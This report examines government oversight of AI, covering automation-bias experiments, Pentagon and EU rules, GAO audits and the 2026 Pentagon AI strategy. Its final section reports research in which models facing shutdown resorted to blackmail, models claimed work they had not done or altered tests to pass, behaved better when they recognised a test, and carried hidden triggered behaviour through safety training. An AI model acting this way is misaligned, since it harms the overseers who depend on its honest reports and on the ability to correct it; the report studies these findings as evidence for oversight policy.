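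In most rounds, a "team member" then gave an opinion, and participants could keep or change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether this adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had been tested extensively, and whether its advice was right. The table gives their estimates of how often participants changed their answer after hearing from the AI.

| Participants' background in AI | Lowest level | Peak | Highest level |
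|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity, such as hearing about AI in the news | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge, from two quiz questions | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience, such as programming | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn found that people who knew a little about AI relied on it most. They compare this to the overconfidence of beginners, who feel competent before they know enough to see the limits. If the pattern holds for government staff, a short introductory course could make them rely on AI more.

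These figures measure reliance rather than error, because changing an answer was often right. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, barely better than guessing, so many had good reason to take advice. The estimates for the most knowledgeable people are also uncertain, since only 25 of the 9,016 participants answered both quiz questions correctly.

Military training might improve judgement. In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They analysed errors in the easier rounds, where a careful observer could work out the right answer.

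Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. Counting only the trials in which the AI was wrong, the estimates are 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had been extensively tested, while testing made almost no difference to the public.

Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training probably helped, but they could not test that directly. The cadets were much better at recognising the aircraft to begin with, scoring 77% in practice against the public's 52%. They also took part three years later, when AI tools were more familiar. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for practice scores, age, sex and background in AI. Background in AI had no detectable effect, so knowledge of AI probably does not explain the cadets' advantage. Something else about West Point or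 the people it selects may matter more.

The cadets seemed no better than the public at accepting good advice, since both groups "rejected" correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. This figure probably exaggerates how much they distrusted the AI because, judging by the number of trials in the analysis, it includes people who already had the right answer and kept it.

Individual reviewers have more trouble catching discrimination than a misidentified aircraft. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, most of whom worked at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, ran an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The participants made hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI system that either discriminated or was programmed to be fair.

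The professionals followed both systems equally often, so their oversight did not filter out the discrimination. The fair system reduced bias by gender but not by nationality. In its summary of the work, the EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

One likely reason is that bias often shows only across many decisions. A loan officer who sees one reasonable-looking rejection cannot tell that the system rejects women more often than similar men. Someone has to compare results for whole groups, which is more a job for an auditor than for the person reviewing each file. The participants were not public officials, but a caseworker who sees one file at a time would face the same difficulty.

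### What the rules now require

The Pentagon's best-known rule on human oversight is in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The 2012 version contained the same phrase. When the Pentagon revised the directive, CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, noted that the phrase was central to the US position in United Nations talks and that changing it would have been very significant. The Arms Control Association pointed out that the revision again left "appropriate" undefined.

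Besides human judgement, the 2023 text of the directive requires realistic testing, training, displays that operators can readily understand, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. But weapons that defend bases against sudden or massed attacks under an operator's supervision, which is roughly what Patriot does, are exempt from this approval.

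Software that only recommends targets falls outside the directive. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue in *AI Decision Support Systems* that officials have neglected these tools because a person still makes the final decision. But the software has already selected and ordered the targets that person sees.

In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* ordered an update of the Pentagon's directive within 90 days, to ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command", and a review every year after that. Two months earlier, the Pentagon had made an unannounced revision to its guidance on choosing targets. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the guidance foresees systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Humans would move from approving each action to supervisory control, where automation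 bias is most dangerous. The guidance also warns against over-reliance on AI.

The European Union's AI Act deals with the problem more directly. Article 14 covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in policing, hiring and decisions about public benefits. It names automation bias as something overseers should stay aware of. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* explains that overseers must also have the necessary competence, training and authority.

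These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU published an amendment nine days before that date, according to the National Law Review. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery.

The directive and the AI Act both adopt the findings only in part. Psychologists had documented automation bias by the late 1990s, before either existed. Lawmakers and officials accepted that overseers need training and clear information, but neither text sets a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. Telling people to be aware of automation bias may not achieve much, since the bias persisted in studies that explicitly warned participants about it. No single study or accident clearly triggered either rule, so a lag cannot be calculated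 as it can for Patriot.

### Why the habit lasts

Human oversight gives an agency someone to hold responsible. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a man because of a false face match, their chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work and said facial recognition had not failed. Green argues that such explanations protect the leaders who chose the system and the companies that sold it. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the June memorandum extends personal responsibility further by making commanders at every level accountable for ensuring that AI does not embed ideological bias or enable unauthorised surveillance, even though most commanders neither build nor test the models.

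Assigning responsibility to a person has benefits besides avoiding blame, and experiments that count errors do not measure them. Armed forces work through orders, and the law of war depends on identifying who gave them. A system that advises a commander fits this arrangement without changing anyone's rank or duties. Civilian agencies have a similar reason to keep officials responsible, since a citizen who objects to a decision needs someone who can listen and change it.

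Oversight also appears to cost almost nothing. A judge or caseworker already makes the decision, so a rule requiring a person to make it needs no new post or budget. In the American city trials, officials readily kept changes to letters that staff already sent. Checking whether the oversight works would be a new task, and often nobody would be responsible for it.

The main drawback of more careful human oversight is that it takes time, which is usually what the agency bought the system to save. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, report that intelligence officials want to use the Pentagon's Maven targeting software to make 1,000 "high-quality" decisions an hour. One Army corps has used Maven with a targeting team of 20 people. If a team of that size shared 1,000 decisions equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

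A much-cited example from Gaza is less certain. Kane and Chaudhry repeat a report by +972 Magazine that Israeli reviewers spent about 20 seconds on each person a system called Lavender had flagged. Israel's military disputes parts of the report. Kahn and colleagues think the claim that reviewers had only seconds was probably wrong. They think the system's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. If so, the main problem was the commanders' standard, and a more attentive reviewer could not have fixed that standard.

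Weak oversight is also hard to see from outside. An official who studies a recommendation and agrees with it leaves the same record as one who approves it without reading it. An agency can therefore satisfy the rule by having a person in place, whether or not that person checks anything, which makes human oversight especially prone to decoupling.

Even critics of weak human oversight rarely want to remove it. Rosen and Anderson-Samways list automation bias among the dangers of military AI, but they recommend naming an accountable individual for each engagement and having operators carefully review every target the AI generates. Green also opposes leaving decisions to algorithms alone. A government that wants to keep using a system may see a person who catches some errors as the safest available choice.

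### When can human oversight work?

Defenders of human oversight argue that it fails when agencies do it badly, and that it can work if reviewers have training, time and the authority to refuse. The best evidence for this in Green's review comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a computer model helps child welfare staff decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. An evaluation of their real work, rather than a laboratory task, found that staff overrode many of the model's errors. Supervisors had full discretion over these decisions. But the evaluation covered only one agency, and other research Green cites found that an algorithm's errors made experts' judgements worse.

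Some agencies require a written reason and a supervisor's approval before an employee may override an algorithm. This may prevent careless overrides, but it also weakens the employee's authority to refuse, because accepting a recommendation takes less effort than rejecting it. An agency could reduce the imbalance by also asking staff to explain a sample of the recommendations they accepted.

Requiring people to make a preliminary decision before they see an algorithm's answer may help more than warning them about bias. Green describes experiments in which people made better use of an algorithm under this requirement. Participants in both aircraft experiments also answered first, and were reminded of that answer before giving a final one. These experiments may therefore understate automation bias in jobs where the computer's recommendation appears first.

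Training can reduce automation bias but does not eliminate it, according to the research Green reviewed. The type of training probably matters. Hawley wanted Patriot crews to have years of practice at the job itself, which is very different from a short course on the risks of AI. The cadets' results are compatible with his view, since knowing more about AI did not appear to protect them.

There is less direct evidence about time. Horowitz and Kahn found that people changed their answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in harder rounds. But participants also saw less of the aircraft in those rounds, so the experiment cannot show how much a few extra seconds would have helped. People may not use extra time to check more. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* describes research from the Wharton business school in which people who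 used language models spent less and less time checking the results.

Human oversight could get weaker as AI becomes more accurate. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier studies that found more automation bias when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. People who almost never see a mistake have little reason to look for one. The AI and its reviewers together may still make fewer errors overall, but the reviewers are more likely to miss the errors the AI does make. An agency therefore cannot assume that reviewers who caught errors in an early version of a tool will catch them in a later, more accurate one.

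An agency can test its reviewers most directly by giving them some recommendations it knows are wrong and counting how many they reject. Mixing in correct recommendations would show how often reviewers overrule the system by mistake. The two results would provide the *c* and *f* in the formula above, and the agency could repeat the test whenever the model or the workload changed. Kane and Chaudhry recommend similar experiments for the Pentagon, to measure how closely operators examine AI output at the speed of real operations. In March 2026 Washington Technology found little evidence that the Pentagon was monitoring how AI affected its users' judgement. A former senior military official suggested that the urgency of deploying the models might be the reason.

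## How much of their own AI safety plans have governments carried out?

Governments have promised many safeguards for their own AI, including human oversight. Since 2020 the Pentagon, US civilian agencies and Britain's defence ministry have also promised to test systems, train staff, list the AI they use and appoint people to take charge of it. Auditors and academics later checked how much of this had been done. By its own records, the Pentagon had finished 35 of the 64 tasks in its main plan after nearly four years. Stanford researchers looked for public evidence that the US federal government had met 45 legal requirements on AI and could confirm fewer than 40% of them.

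Most of these checks counted documents, committees and filled posts, so they are better evidence of effort than of safety. A low count can have several explanations.

### From five principles to 64 tasks

In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI, two of which directly concern safety. The "reliable" principle is that every system should have defined uses and be tested for them throughout its life. The "governable" principle is that people should be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The other three cover personal responsibility, bias, and whether staff understand the technology they work with.

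The principles assigned nobody specific tasks. Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy secretary, began to change that in May 2021 with a memo from the Department of Defense (2021) to its senior leaders. She listed six tenets: oversight structures, troops' trust in AI, management of AI from purchase to retirement, requirements, work with allies and outside experts, and a trained workforce. In defence buying, requirements are the formal list of what a new system must do, so the manufacturer must meet any safety condition on that list.

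Hicks also created the Responsible AI Working Council, with members from the armed services and from offices such as the chief weapons tester's. She gave it 150 days to write a final plan. The plan was due on 23 October 2021 but is dated June 2022, about eight months later.

The plan, published by the Department of Defense (2022), divides the work into tasks called "lines of effort" and names an office to lead each one. The tasks vary widely in difficulty. Two of the harder ones are to develop a framework for testing AI at every stage of its life and to find ways for users and developers to report concerns. A much easier one is to "explore whether" new weapons need an extra review to check that they fit the principles. The first task listed is to fully staff the office that will run the programme.

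The plan was meant to increase speed as well as safety. The council argued that trustworthy AI would remove "uncertainty and hesitancy" and so help the Pentagon move faster. This gave people who mainly wanted speed a reason to support the plan, but it also meant the plan could lose support if leaders came to believe that AI would spread faster without it.

### GAO's review of October 2026

GAO reviewed the plan at the request of a Senate committee and published its report on 14 October 2026. Military Times reported that 29 of the 64 tasks were incomplete as of April 2026. GAO took this figure from the records of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer's office, which runs the programme, so it relies on the office's own judgement of which tasks are finished.

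The figure also gives every task the same weight. If each unfinished task mattered three times as much as each finished one, the Pentagon would be 29% of the way through its plan, instead of 55%. If the finished tasks mattered three times as much, it would be 78% of the way through. The public figures do not show which estimate is closer to the truth.

A 2023 memo authorised ten posts for the Responsible AI programme, including one for an ethicist. GAO found that the office had filled three by February 2026, and its officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation.

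The working council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four parts of the Pentagon told GAO that they had problems during those months that working together could have helped solve. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), the Joint Staff had trouble coordinating its work on the 2022 plan. Air Force officials, who were building their own oversight structure, struggled to find out what other parts of the Pentagon were doing.

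GAO recommended giving the council a charter that sets out its duties and how often it meets, because without one the council could lapse again. It also recommended dealing with the programme's staffing needs. The Pentagon agreed with both recommendations by email. It had given itself much the same instructions more than four years earlier, in the June 2022 plan, which directed the council to formalise its role through a charter and the AI office to fill its posts.

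KJZZ reported that the Pentagon had done neither by 22 October. Eight days is too short a time to conclude much from, but the Pentagon did not reply when a reporter asked when it would act.

### Officials' answers about ten projects

GAO also asked ten parts of the Pentagon, including the Army, Navy and Cyber Command, about one AI project each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports their answers.

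| What officials said about their project | Projects out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Had taken at least one step on oversight structures | 10 |
| Had set up an oversight body in guidance, or begun to | 9 |
| Had set up oversight activities in guidance, or begun to | 7 |
| Would monitor the system's output continuously after deployment | 7 |
| Had identified risks in operational use | 6 |
| Had no requirements that matched the tenets | 4 |
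| Did not know whether continuous monitoring would happen | 3 |

Two more projects had an oversight body than had assigned it any work. The difference is small, but Meyer and Rowan's theory predicts it, since a committee is easier to create and to show to outsiders than regular checks are.

The six projects with identified risks are not necessarily riskier than the other four, whose teams may have safe systems or may not have looked very hard for risks. The three "don't know" answers about monitoring are more worrying, because the Pentagon had committed in 2020 to testing AI throughout its life. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that some of the projects were at an early stage, so their managers may not have decided yet.

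The results may not hold for the rest of the Pentagon. GAO did not pick the projects at random, and the Pentagon had counted 378 uses of AI by February 2026, a figure its officials thought was too low. Respondents were describing their own projects, which probably made their answers more favourable. The survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025, mostly or entirely while the council was not meeting. It also came before the January 2026 strategy, which put speed first.

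Some obstacles had little to do with the council or the empty posts. According to Bot Mutiny, the Marine Corps reported that it could not use the Pentagon's Responsible AI tools on classified systems. The Air Force complained that companies did not reveal enough about the data and algorithms behind their models. Hiring seven more people would not directly fix either problem, but a larger staff might adapt the tools for classified systems or help negotiate better contracts.

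### Two older audits of the Pentagon

GAO had warned about related problems twice before. In its 2022 audit, it recommended that the Pentagon define each organisation's role in AI work, the only recommendation from that audit still open. In September 2024, officials told GAO that they would publish a charter for the AI office by October, followed by a directive defining those roles. They published the charter in November but had still not published the directive by August 2025, when the Pentagon moved the AI office to a different part of the department and ordered a rewrite of the charter.

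In December 2023 GAO reported that the Pentagon could not fully identify which of its staff worked on AI. It recommended that the Pentagon put somebody in charge of identifying them and set a timeline. The Pentagon partly agreed, and in August 2024 it sent GAO a plan to label AI jobs in its personnel records by September 2026 and to finish the remaining work by March 2027. It also said it would need more money. GAO had heard nothing further by September 2025.

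| | Management of AI | AI workforce | Responsible AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of finding | February 2022, published in March | December 2023 | October 2026 |
| First response | Agreed with all seven recommendations | Partly agreed with all three | Agreed with both |
| Adopted | A strategy, a review process, a glossary and other documents | A staffing plan that partly meets one recommendation | Nothing by 22 October 2026 |
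| Not adopted | A definition of who is responsible for what | A person in charge of identifying AI staff, and a full timeline | A council charter and a response to the staffing needs |
| Trigger | The audit itself for the glossary; a 2023 executive order for the inventory plan | None on record | None so far |

The Pentagon has mostly adopted the recommendations that one office could satisfy by writing a document. Those still open involve dividing work or staff among organisations that do not answer to one another. The same difficulty kept the Army's evaluators from getting Patriot's training fixed in 2006.

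The workforce audit also shows why the empty posts are hard to judge. If the Pentagon does not know how many people work on AI, nobody can tell whether the armed services have enough specialists to make up for a small central office.

### The cut to the operational test office

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff of DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent weapons testing office, from 94 people to about 45. He cited an internal review, which found that the office was doing redundant and non-essential work that the law did not require and that made it harder to get weapons to troops quickly. The Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year.

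Under the 2022 plan, the same office was supposed to help design the framework for testing AI and build testing tools for the rest of the Pentagon. The plan also named it among the oversight bodies that needed enough qualified staff to supervise AI. The cut therefore nearly reversed part of the plan, although Hegseth did not present it as a decision about AI.

A smaller office need not mean less testing, because the armed services run most operational tests themselves. DOT&E mainly approves their plans, watches the tests and reports the results to Congress. If the review was right that some of DOT&E's work duplicated other work, the Pentagon may have lost little. But the office's independence has mattered in the past, as when its director reported the gap in Patriot training, which the Army had little reason to publicise.

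The Pentagon may not know what it lost through staff reductions either. It shed about 10% of its civilian staff in 2025 without consistently analysing the effect on readiness, according to *GAO Says DOD Hasn't Analyzed Impact Of Workforce Cuts* (Lyskawa, 2026).

Hegseth's reason depends on the assumption that testing slows the delivery of useful weapons. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argued in Military Times that responsible AI is "the same as operationally effective AI", because tests show commanders where a system works and where it fails. Both can be true, because a test may delay a weapon by months and still save time overall if it finds a fault that would have taken the weapon out of service later. The Pentagon could learn how often that happens with AI by comparing projects, but only if it keeps enough testers to record the results.

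### What civilian agencies carried out

Lawrence, Cui and Ho, in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, examined two executive orders and a law that together set the main AI requirements for US agencies at the time. They broke the texts into 45 requirements and searched for public evidence that the government had met each one. They could confirm fewer than 40%. They also checked up to 220 agencies and found that nearly half had not published the required list of their AI uses, including some agencies that were clearly using machine learning.

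Agencies may have met some of the requirements that researchers cannot confirm by doing the work out of public view. This explanation does not apply to the lists, which agencies were required to publish. In a white paper on the same work, Lawrence, Cui and Ho blame a "leadership vacuum and capacity gap" and write that checking boxes "is not the end itself".

GAO's December 2023 audit checked the lists of AI uses that 23 large civilian agencies had produced, but did not cover the Pentagon. Twenty of the agencies reported about 1,200 current or planned uses, but only five gave complete information about every use. GAO made 35 recommendations, including one to the Department of Veterans Affairs, which still had not updated its list when GAO later testified about the department, even though it reported more AI uses in 2024 than in 2023. These lists matter for safety because officials cannot test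 an AI system, or stop using it, if they do not know their agency has it.

In 2024 the White House budget office required agencies to publish plans for complying with its new AI rules. Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* counted what 42 of these plans contained:

| What the plan contained | Agencies out of 42 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An internal body to govern AI | 37 | 88% |
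| Barriers to responsible use of AI | 28 | 67% |
| Internal guidance on generative AI | 25 | 60% |
| Safeguards and oversight for generative AI | 14 | 33% |
| Details of how those safeguards work | 9 | 21% |

The numbers are lower for commitments closer to daily work. The 21% figure is a fair measure of how many agencies gave outsiders enough detail to check their safeguards, but it probably underestimates how many had good safeguards, because some agencies may not have described theirs. Some agencies had not published a plan. Of 11 large independent agencies, three met the deadline by publishing a plan or declaring that they used no AI, and three more followed within weeks.

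GAO audited a working system rather than an agency's paperwork when it compared a Department of Homeland Security tool, which finds personal information in cybersecurity data, with 11 recommended practices. The department fully followed four and partly followed five, according to OrangeSlices AI's *Fully Implementing Key Practices Could Help DHS Ensure Responsible Use for Cybersecurity*. It did not follow the other two, which were to document the sources of the tool's data and assess the data's reliability. GAO made eight recommendations. A tool built on unrepresentative data may miss some kinds of personal information, and staff would have no obvious reason to suspect it. An agency could have a governance body, a published plan and an accurate list of its systems without discovering this gap.

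In a 2026 review of 13 AI purchases, GAO found that four agencies, including the Pentagon and Homeland Security, were not yet systematically collecting lessons from them. The White House budget office wanted agencies to share such lessons through a website run by the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's buying, but that agency was one of the four. Officials may therefore repeat another department's mistakes, such as signing a contract that doesn't guarantee access to test results.

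### The rules for high-impact AI

The strongest safeguards on paper are in the White House budget office's April 2025 memo. An agency has to test each high-impact system before use, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train its operators, provide human oversight, give the public a way to appeal, and ask users for feedback. Agencies had one year to comply, obtain a waiver or stop using the system. To get a waiver, an agency has to argue in writing that the safeguard would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations.

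The deadline passed in April 2026, but there still appears to be no public, government-wide count of how many systems met the rules, how many received waivers and how many were shut down. Agencies must publish their own waivers, so a researcher could assemble part of the answer. But a low number of waivers might mean either that agencies were complying or that they had avoided needing waivers by deciding that few of their systems were high-impact. To find out which, an auditor would have to examine the systems that agencies didn't label high-impact as well as the ones they did.

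The rules also changed while agencies were still preparing to follow them. A 2024 memo described by the Federation of American Scientists already required risk assessments, safeguards for risky systems and a waiver process. The Trump administration replaced it about a year later. The two memos have much in common, so the earlier work was not wasted. But agencies had to revise their policies, and the 42 plans that Stanford HAI counted were written for rules that were no longer in force. Repeated changes like this make delays hard to measure, because each new memo sets a new deadline and an agency that missed the old one is no longer officially late.

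### Britain and Germany

Britain's defence ministry took a similar path to the Pentagon's. In 2021 it set up an expert panel to advise on AI ethics. It published a policy on safe and responsible AI in 2022 and later turned it into a more detailed directive. The Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork Responsible AI Senior Officers Report 2025* (2025) describes the progress of its Responsible AI Senior Officers.

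The title is modest, and the ministry was reporting on its own work. Britain has no public equivalent of GAO's count of 64 tasks, so there is no way to tell whether the ministry has carried out more of its plan than the Pentagon has. Governments also find it easy to appoint officers. According to GAO, one of the first tasks the Pentagon completed was having each part of the department name or hire a Responsible AI lead. Those leads needed a council to work together, but it stopped meeting.

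Unlike the Pentagon's council, German compliance teams can block a project, but they seldom hear about a system once it is running, according to German officials whom Schmitz and colleagues interviewed. An audit that counted approvals might therefore give a German agency a perfect score even if nobody had looked at the system since its launch. The risk is greater for AI than for most software because a supplier may update a model after the compliance team has approved it.

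The two approaches could complement each other. German teams must say yes or no at a clear point. The American plan includes continuous monitoring but gives no one the same clear power to stop a project when monitoring finds a problem.

### Why the plans fell short

Unfilled posts are the easiest cause to count and the one that agencies admit most readily. Lack of resources and lack of expertise were among the most common barriers in the plans that Stanford HAI examined. The Pentagon's Responsible AI division plainly had too few staff for its work, with three of its ten Responsible AI posts filled. The division, led by Matthew Kuan Johnson, builds testing tools, wrote the department's policy on generative AI and runs its attempts to make frontier models misbehave, according to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Dr. Matthew Kuan Johnson*. Johnson also chairs a White House group that helps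 civilian agencies comply with the federal rules on AI risk.

But a post can stay empty because the work is a low priority. The Pentagon authorised these jobs in 2023, well before the reorganisation that officials gave as a reason for not filling them. This fits what American city officials said about needing their leaders to prioritise the work, though the public record does not show whether the office tried to recruit and failed.

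Unclear authority is the likelier explanation when everyone agrees with a recommendation and nothing happens. In 2022 the Pentagon accepted a recommendation to define who does what on AI, but GAO still listed it as open in May 2026. A reorganisation made defining those roles harder. Until August 2025 the head of the AI office reported directly to the deputy secretary, who can give instructions across the whole department. The office now sits under the head of research and engineering, one level further down. The 2022 plan relied on the old arrangement, because the council was supposed to take serious obstacles to the deputy secretary.

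Officials told GAO that the Responsible AI Division's job was to speed up the adoption of AI through rigorous testing while "streamlining policy/regulatory barriers". These duties are awkward to combine because the division has to decide for itself when a safeguard has become a barrier.

Changed priorities can hold up a plan even where posts are filled and authority is clear, though sometimes the new priority is also safety work. The council stopped meeting partly because the division was writing guidance on generative AI and contributing to government-wide material on AI risk. The test office, by contrast, was cut because a leader decided that the Pentagon needed less of a particular kind of checking. Three senators had this second kind of change in mind when they wrote in September 2026 that defence and intelligence agencies were putting rapid adoption ahead of "effective governance". More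 staff would have helped with the council's problem but would do little about a decision to test less.

Missing public records affect how much work is counted as done, as well as the work itself. They probably explain part of the low figure in the Stanford review and could explain much of what remains unknown about high-impact AI. This problem is easier to fix than the others, because an agency that has done the work only has to publish it. The exception is classified projects, where an auditor with clearance has to check the work.

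Nobody has published a breakdown by cause of the Pentagon's 29 unfinished tasks. Low priority seems the best explanation for the two problems GAO singled out, the council and the empty posts. Writing a charter for the council takes little money and few people, and the Pentagon's plan had called for one since 2022.

### What a finished task proves

In a 2022 audit, GAO recommended that the Pentagon adopt common terms for its AI work. The Pentagon's AI office issued a memo with a shared glossary in September 2023, and GAO closed the recommendation as implemented. In a separate audit of the AI workforce, GAO found that the Pentagon's plans still used inconsistent terms after the memo, such as "innovation workforce" and "digital talent". This is a small and mostly harmless case of decoupling, in which an organization adopts a rule without changing its practice. It is visible only because GAO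 happened to look at both the rule and the practice.

GAO also closed a recommendation on performance measures, accepting that its intent had been met. In its 2023 strategy, the Pentagon promised to establish such measures, and guidance in 2024 described a process for developing them. An auditor can reasonably accept this when the recommendation was to issue guidance, but the closure doesn't show whether any AI system performed better afterwards.

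Status labels can also make recommendations look finished when they aren't. The Pentagon's inspector general (DoD OIG) marks a recommendation "resolved" once managers have agreed to act or proposed a way to deal with the problem, and "closed" only after it has verified the work. In its evaluation of how the AI office governed and bought AI, one of the two recommendations was closed and the other was resolved but not yet closed.

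Finished tasks still have some value, because a testing framework is easier to put into practice once it has been written, even if nobody uses it yet, and a published list of AI systems gives journalists and auditors somewhere to start. A test template could last, like the American cities' reworded letters, if it replaced a form that programme managers already have to fill in. If it were an extra document with no place in the approval process, it would probably be dropped, as most of the cities' new letters were.

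Auditors could get better evidence from the systems themselves. They could count the serious faults testers found before a system entered service, how many of those the agency fixed, and how many systems it delayed or withdrew. They could also record how often human reviewers rejected wrong recommendations that testers had planted. A higher fault count might mean worse systems or better tests, so auditors would have to check how thoroughly the testers had searched. For secret weapons, the public would still have to rely on someone else's summary of the results.

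An unfinished task does not prove that a system is unsafe. The armed services have their own testers, and a project team with good testers can run a safe system even when the central council is not meeting. The seven officials who told GAO that their projects would have continuous monitoring may well have been right. GAO recorded their stated plans, and checking whether they carried them out would require visiting each project after its system entered service.

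## How has the US military responded to evidence that frontier models are unreliable or misaligned?

The Pentagon wrote its 2022 plan for responsible AI a few months before ChatGPT came out. In January 2026 it set out to give frontier models to about three million troops and civilian staff, including those who work with classified material. By then researchers had good evidence that such models sometimes deceive their users, cheat at tasks, and behave better when they detect signs of a test. Pentagon leaders accepted that the models were imperfect but judged that moving slowly was more dangerous. Most of the pressure for caution came from Congress and from Anthropic, a supplier that refused to let the military use its model for two purposes.

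### What researchers have found

Misalignment can be harder to spot than ordinary unreliability because a misaligned model may pass its tests. In an example from CNAS's *Off Target* (2026), researchers trained a model to reach a coin at the end of an obstacle course. The coin was always at the right-hand end, so the model learned to go right. The mistake became visible only when the researchers moved the coin and the model ignored it. Making the model more capable would have made it faster without correcting the mistake.

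The most alarming results with frontier models come from staged situations. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic let leading models read and send email at a fictional company. The emails showed that the models faced shutdown and that an executive was having an affair, and the models regularly tried blackmail. Critics called the scenario unrealistic, and Anthropic's researchers agreed that a model in real use would be unlikely to encounter so many cues at once.

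Misbehaviour in more ordinary use is milder. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on conversations that resembled real ones and found that it sometimes invented facts and citations, or claimed to have done things it hadn't, even though its written reasoning contradicted this. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, occasionally altered a program's tests to make its work appear to succeed, even when its instructions forbade this.

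Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the exact rates matter less than the trend, which is uneven. According to CNAS, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet were more capable than earlier models but also unusually prone to cheating. Both companies then released even more capable models that misbehaved less. An agency that installs each new model as it appears will therefore sometimes get one that is less safe than the model it replaced.

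### Which military routines the evidence challenges

Armed forces are used to testing a system before they field it and then relying on the result. This works poorly for frontier models because suppliers replace them so often. A Claude model on a military network does not change by itself, but its successor is trained separately. War also produces situations that testers did not think of, and a mistake like the one about the coin would show up in those situations.

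A second routine is to judge a system by its outputs. In some of Anthropic's tests for misalignment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated more than 80% of the time that it might be in a test, compared with less than 10% for the previous model. Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more when Anthropic suppressed the parts of the model linked to this awareness.

A simple calculation shows how much this could distort a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share *m* of the tasks it takes to be real, never misbehaves when it suspects a test, and recognises a share *a* of its tests. Testers will then see misbehaviour at the rate

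(1 − a) × m

If a model misbehaves 5% of the time except in tests it recognises, where it always behaves well, then recognising 10% of its tests means it will misbehave in 4.5% of them. A model that recognises 80% will misbehave in 1%, so it would look more than four times safer but be no safer in use. Real models' behaviour doesn't depend so strictly on whether they recognise a test, so this is closer to a worst case than an estimate.

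Some faults may not appear in tests. Anthropic trained experimental models to behave normally until a particular trigger appeared. The models passed standard safety tests, and the hidden behaviour survived further safety training. CNAS concludes that buyers need to know how a developer trained a model as well as how it performs. It also warns buyers not to penalise developers whenever a model's written reasoning reveals bad intentions. Developers might respond by training the model to hide such reasoning, and testers would lose one of their best ways to detect those intentions.

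The third routine is prioritising speed when buying AI. CNAS accepts that the Pentagon should adopt AI urgently, but expects trust to replace capability as the main limit on the military's use of it. Its recommendations include exercises in which testers assume that the model is working against its operators and check whether the safeguards would contain it. This resembles Sandia's approach to burned circuits in nuclear weapons. CNAS also concedes that there has been little research into whether military settings make misaligned behaviour more likely.

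### The strategy of 9 January 2026

In an AI strategy memo from the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The memo does not define alignment, but the Pentagon AI office's glossary, which CNAS quotes, defines it as how far a model's behaviour and outputs represent human preferences or values. That definition could cover a chatbot's political slant as well as a model that deceives its operator, so it is unclear how much of the safety research Hegseth had in mind.

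The rest of the memo turns this judgement into instructions:

- The AI office must arrange with suppliers for the latest models to reach users within 30 days of their public release. This is to be a "primary procurement criterion".
- A "Barrier Removal Board" meets every month and can waive any requirement that does not come from a law. The head of research and engineering, Emil Michael, was to set it up.
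- Contracts for AI services must allow "any lawful use" of the model. Officials had 180 days, until early July, to add this wording.
- The AI office must measure how fast projects deploy AI, how much people use it and what effect it has on missions. Future funding will depend mainly on the last two.

The board's power is broad because so many of the safeguards on military AI are the Pentagon's own policies, including the 2020 ethical principles, the 2022 plan and the directive on autonomous weapons. The strategy's public text mentions test and evaluation only once, in a list of areas where officials should remove "blockers". It doesn't require the board to publish its waivers, although the White House budget office's rules require civilian agencies to publish theirs.

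The choice of measures may matter as much as the board. Project leaders must report on speed every month, but the memo includes no measure of errors or failures. American city officials said they most needed priority from their leaders. Here the leaders' priority is speed, and a project manager who delays a model for further tests will look worse in the monthly reports to Hegseth's deputy.

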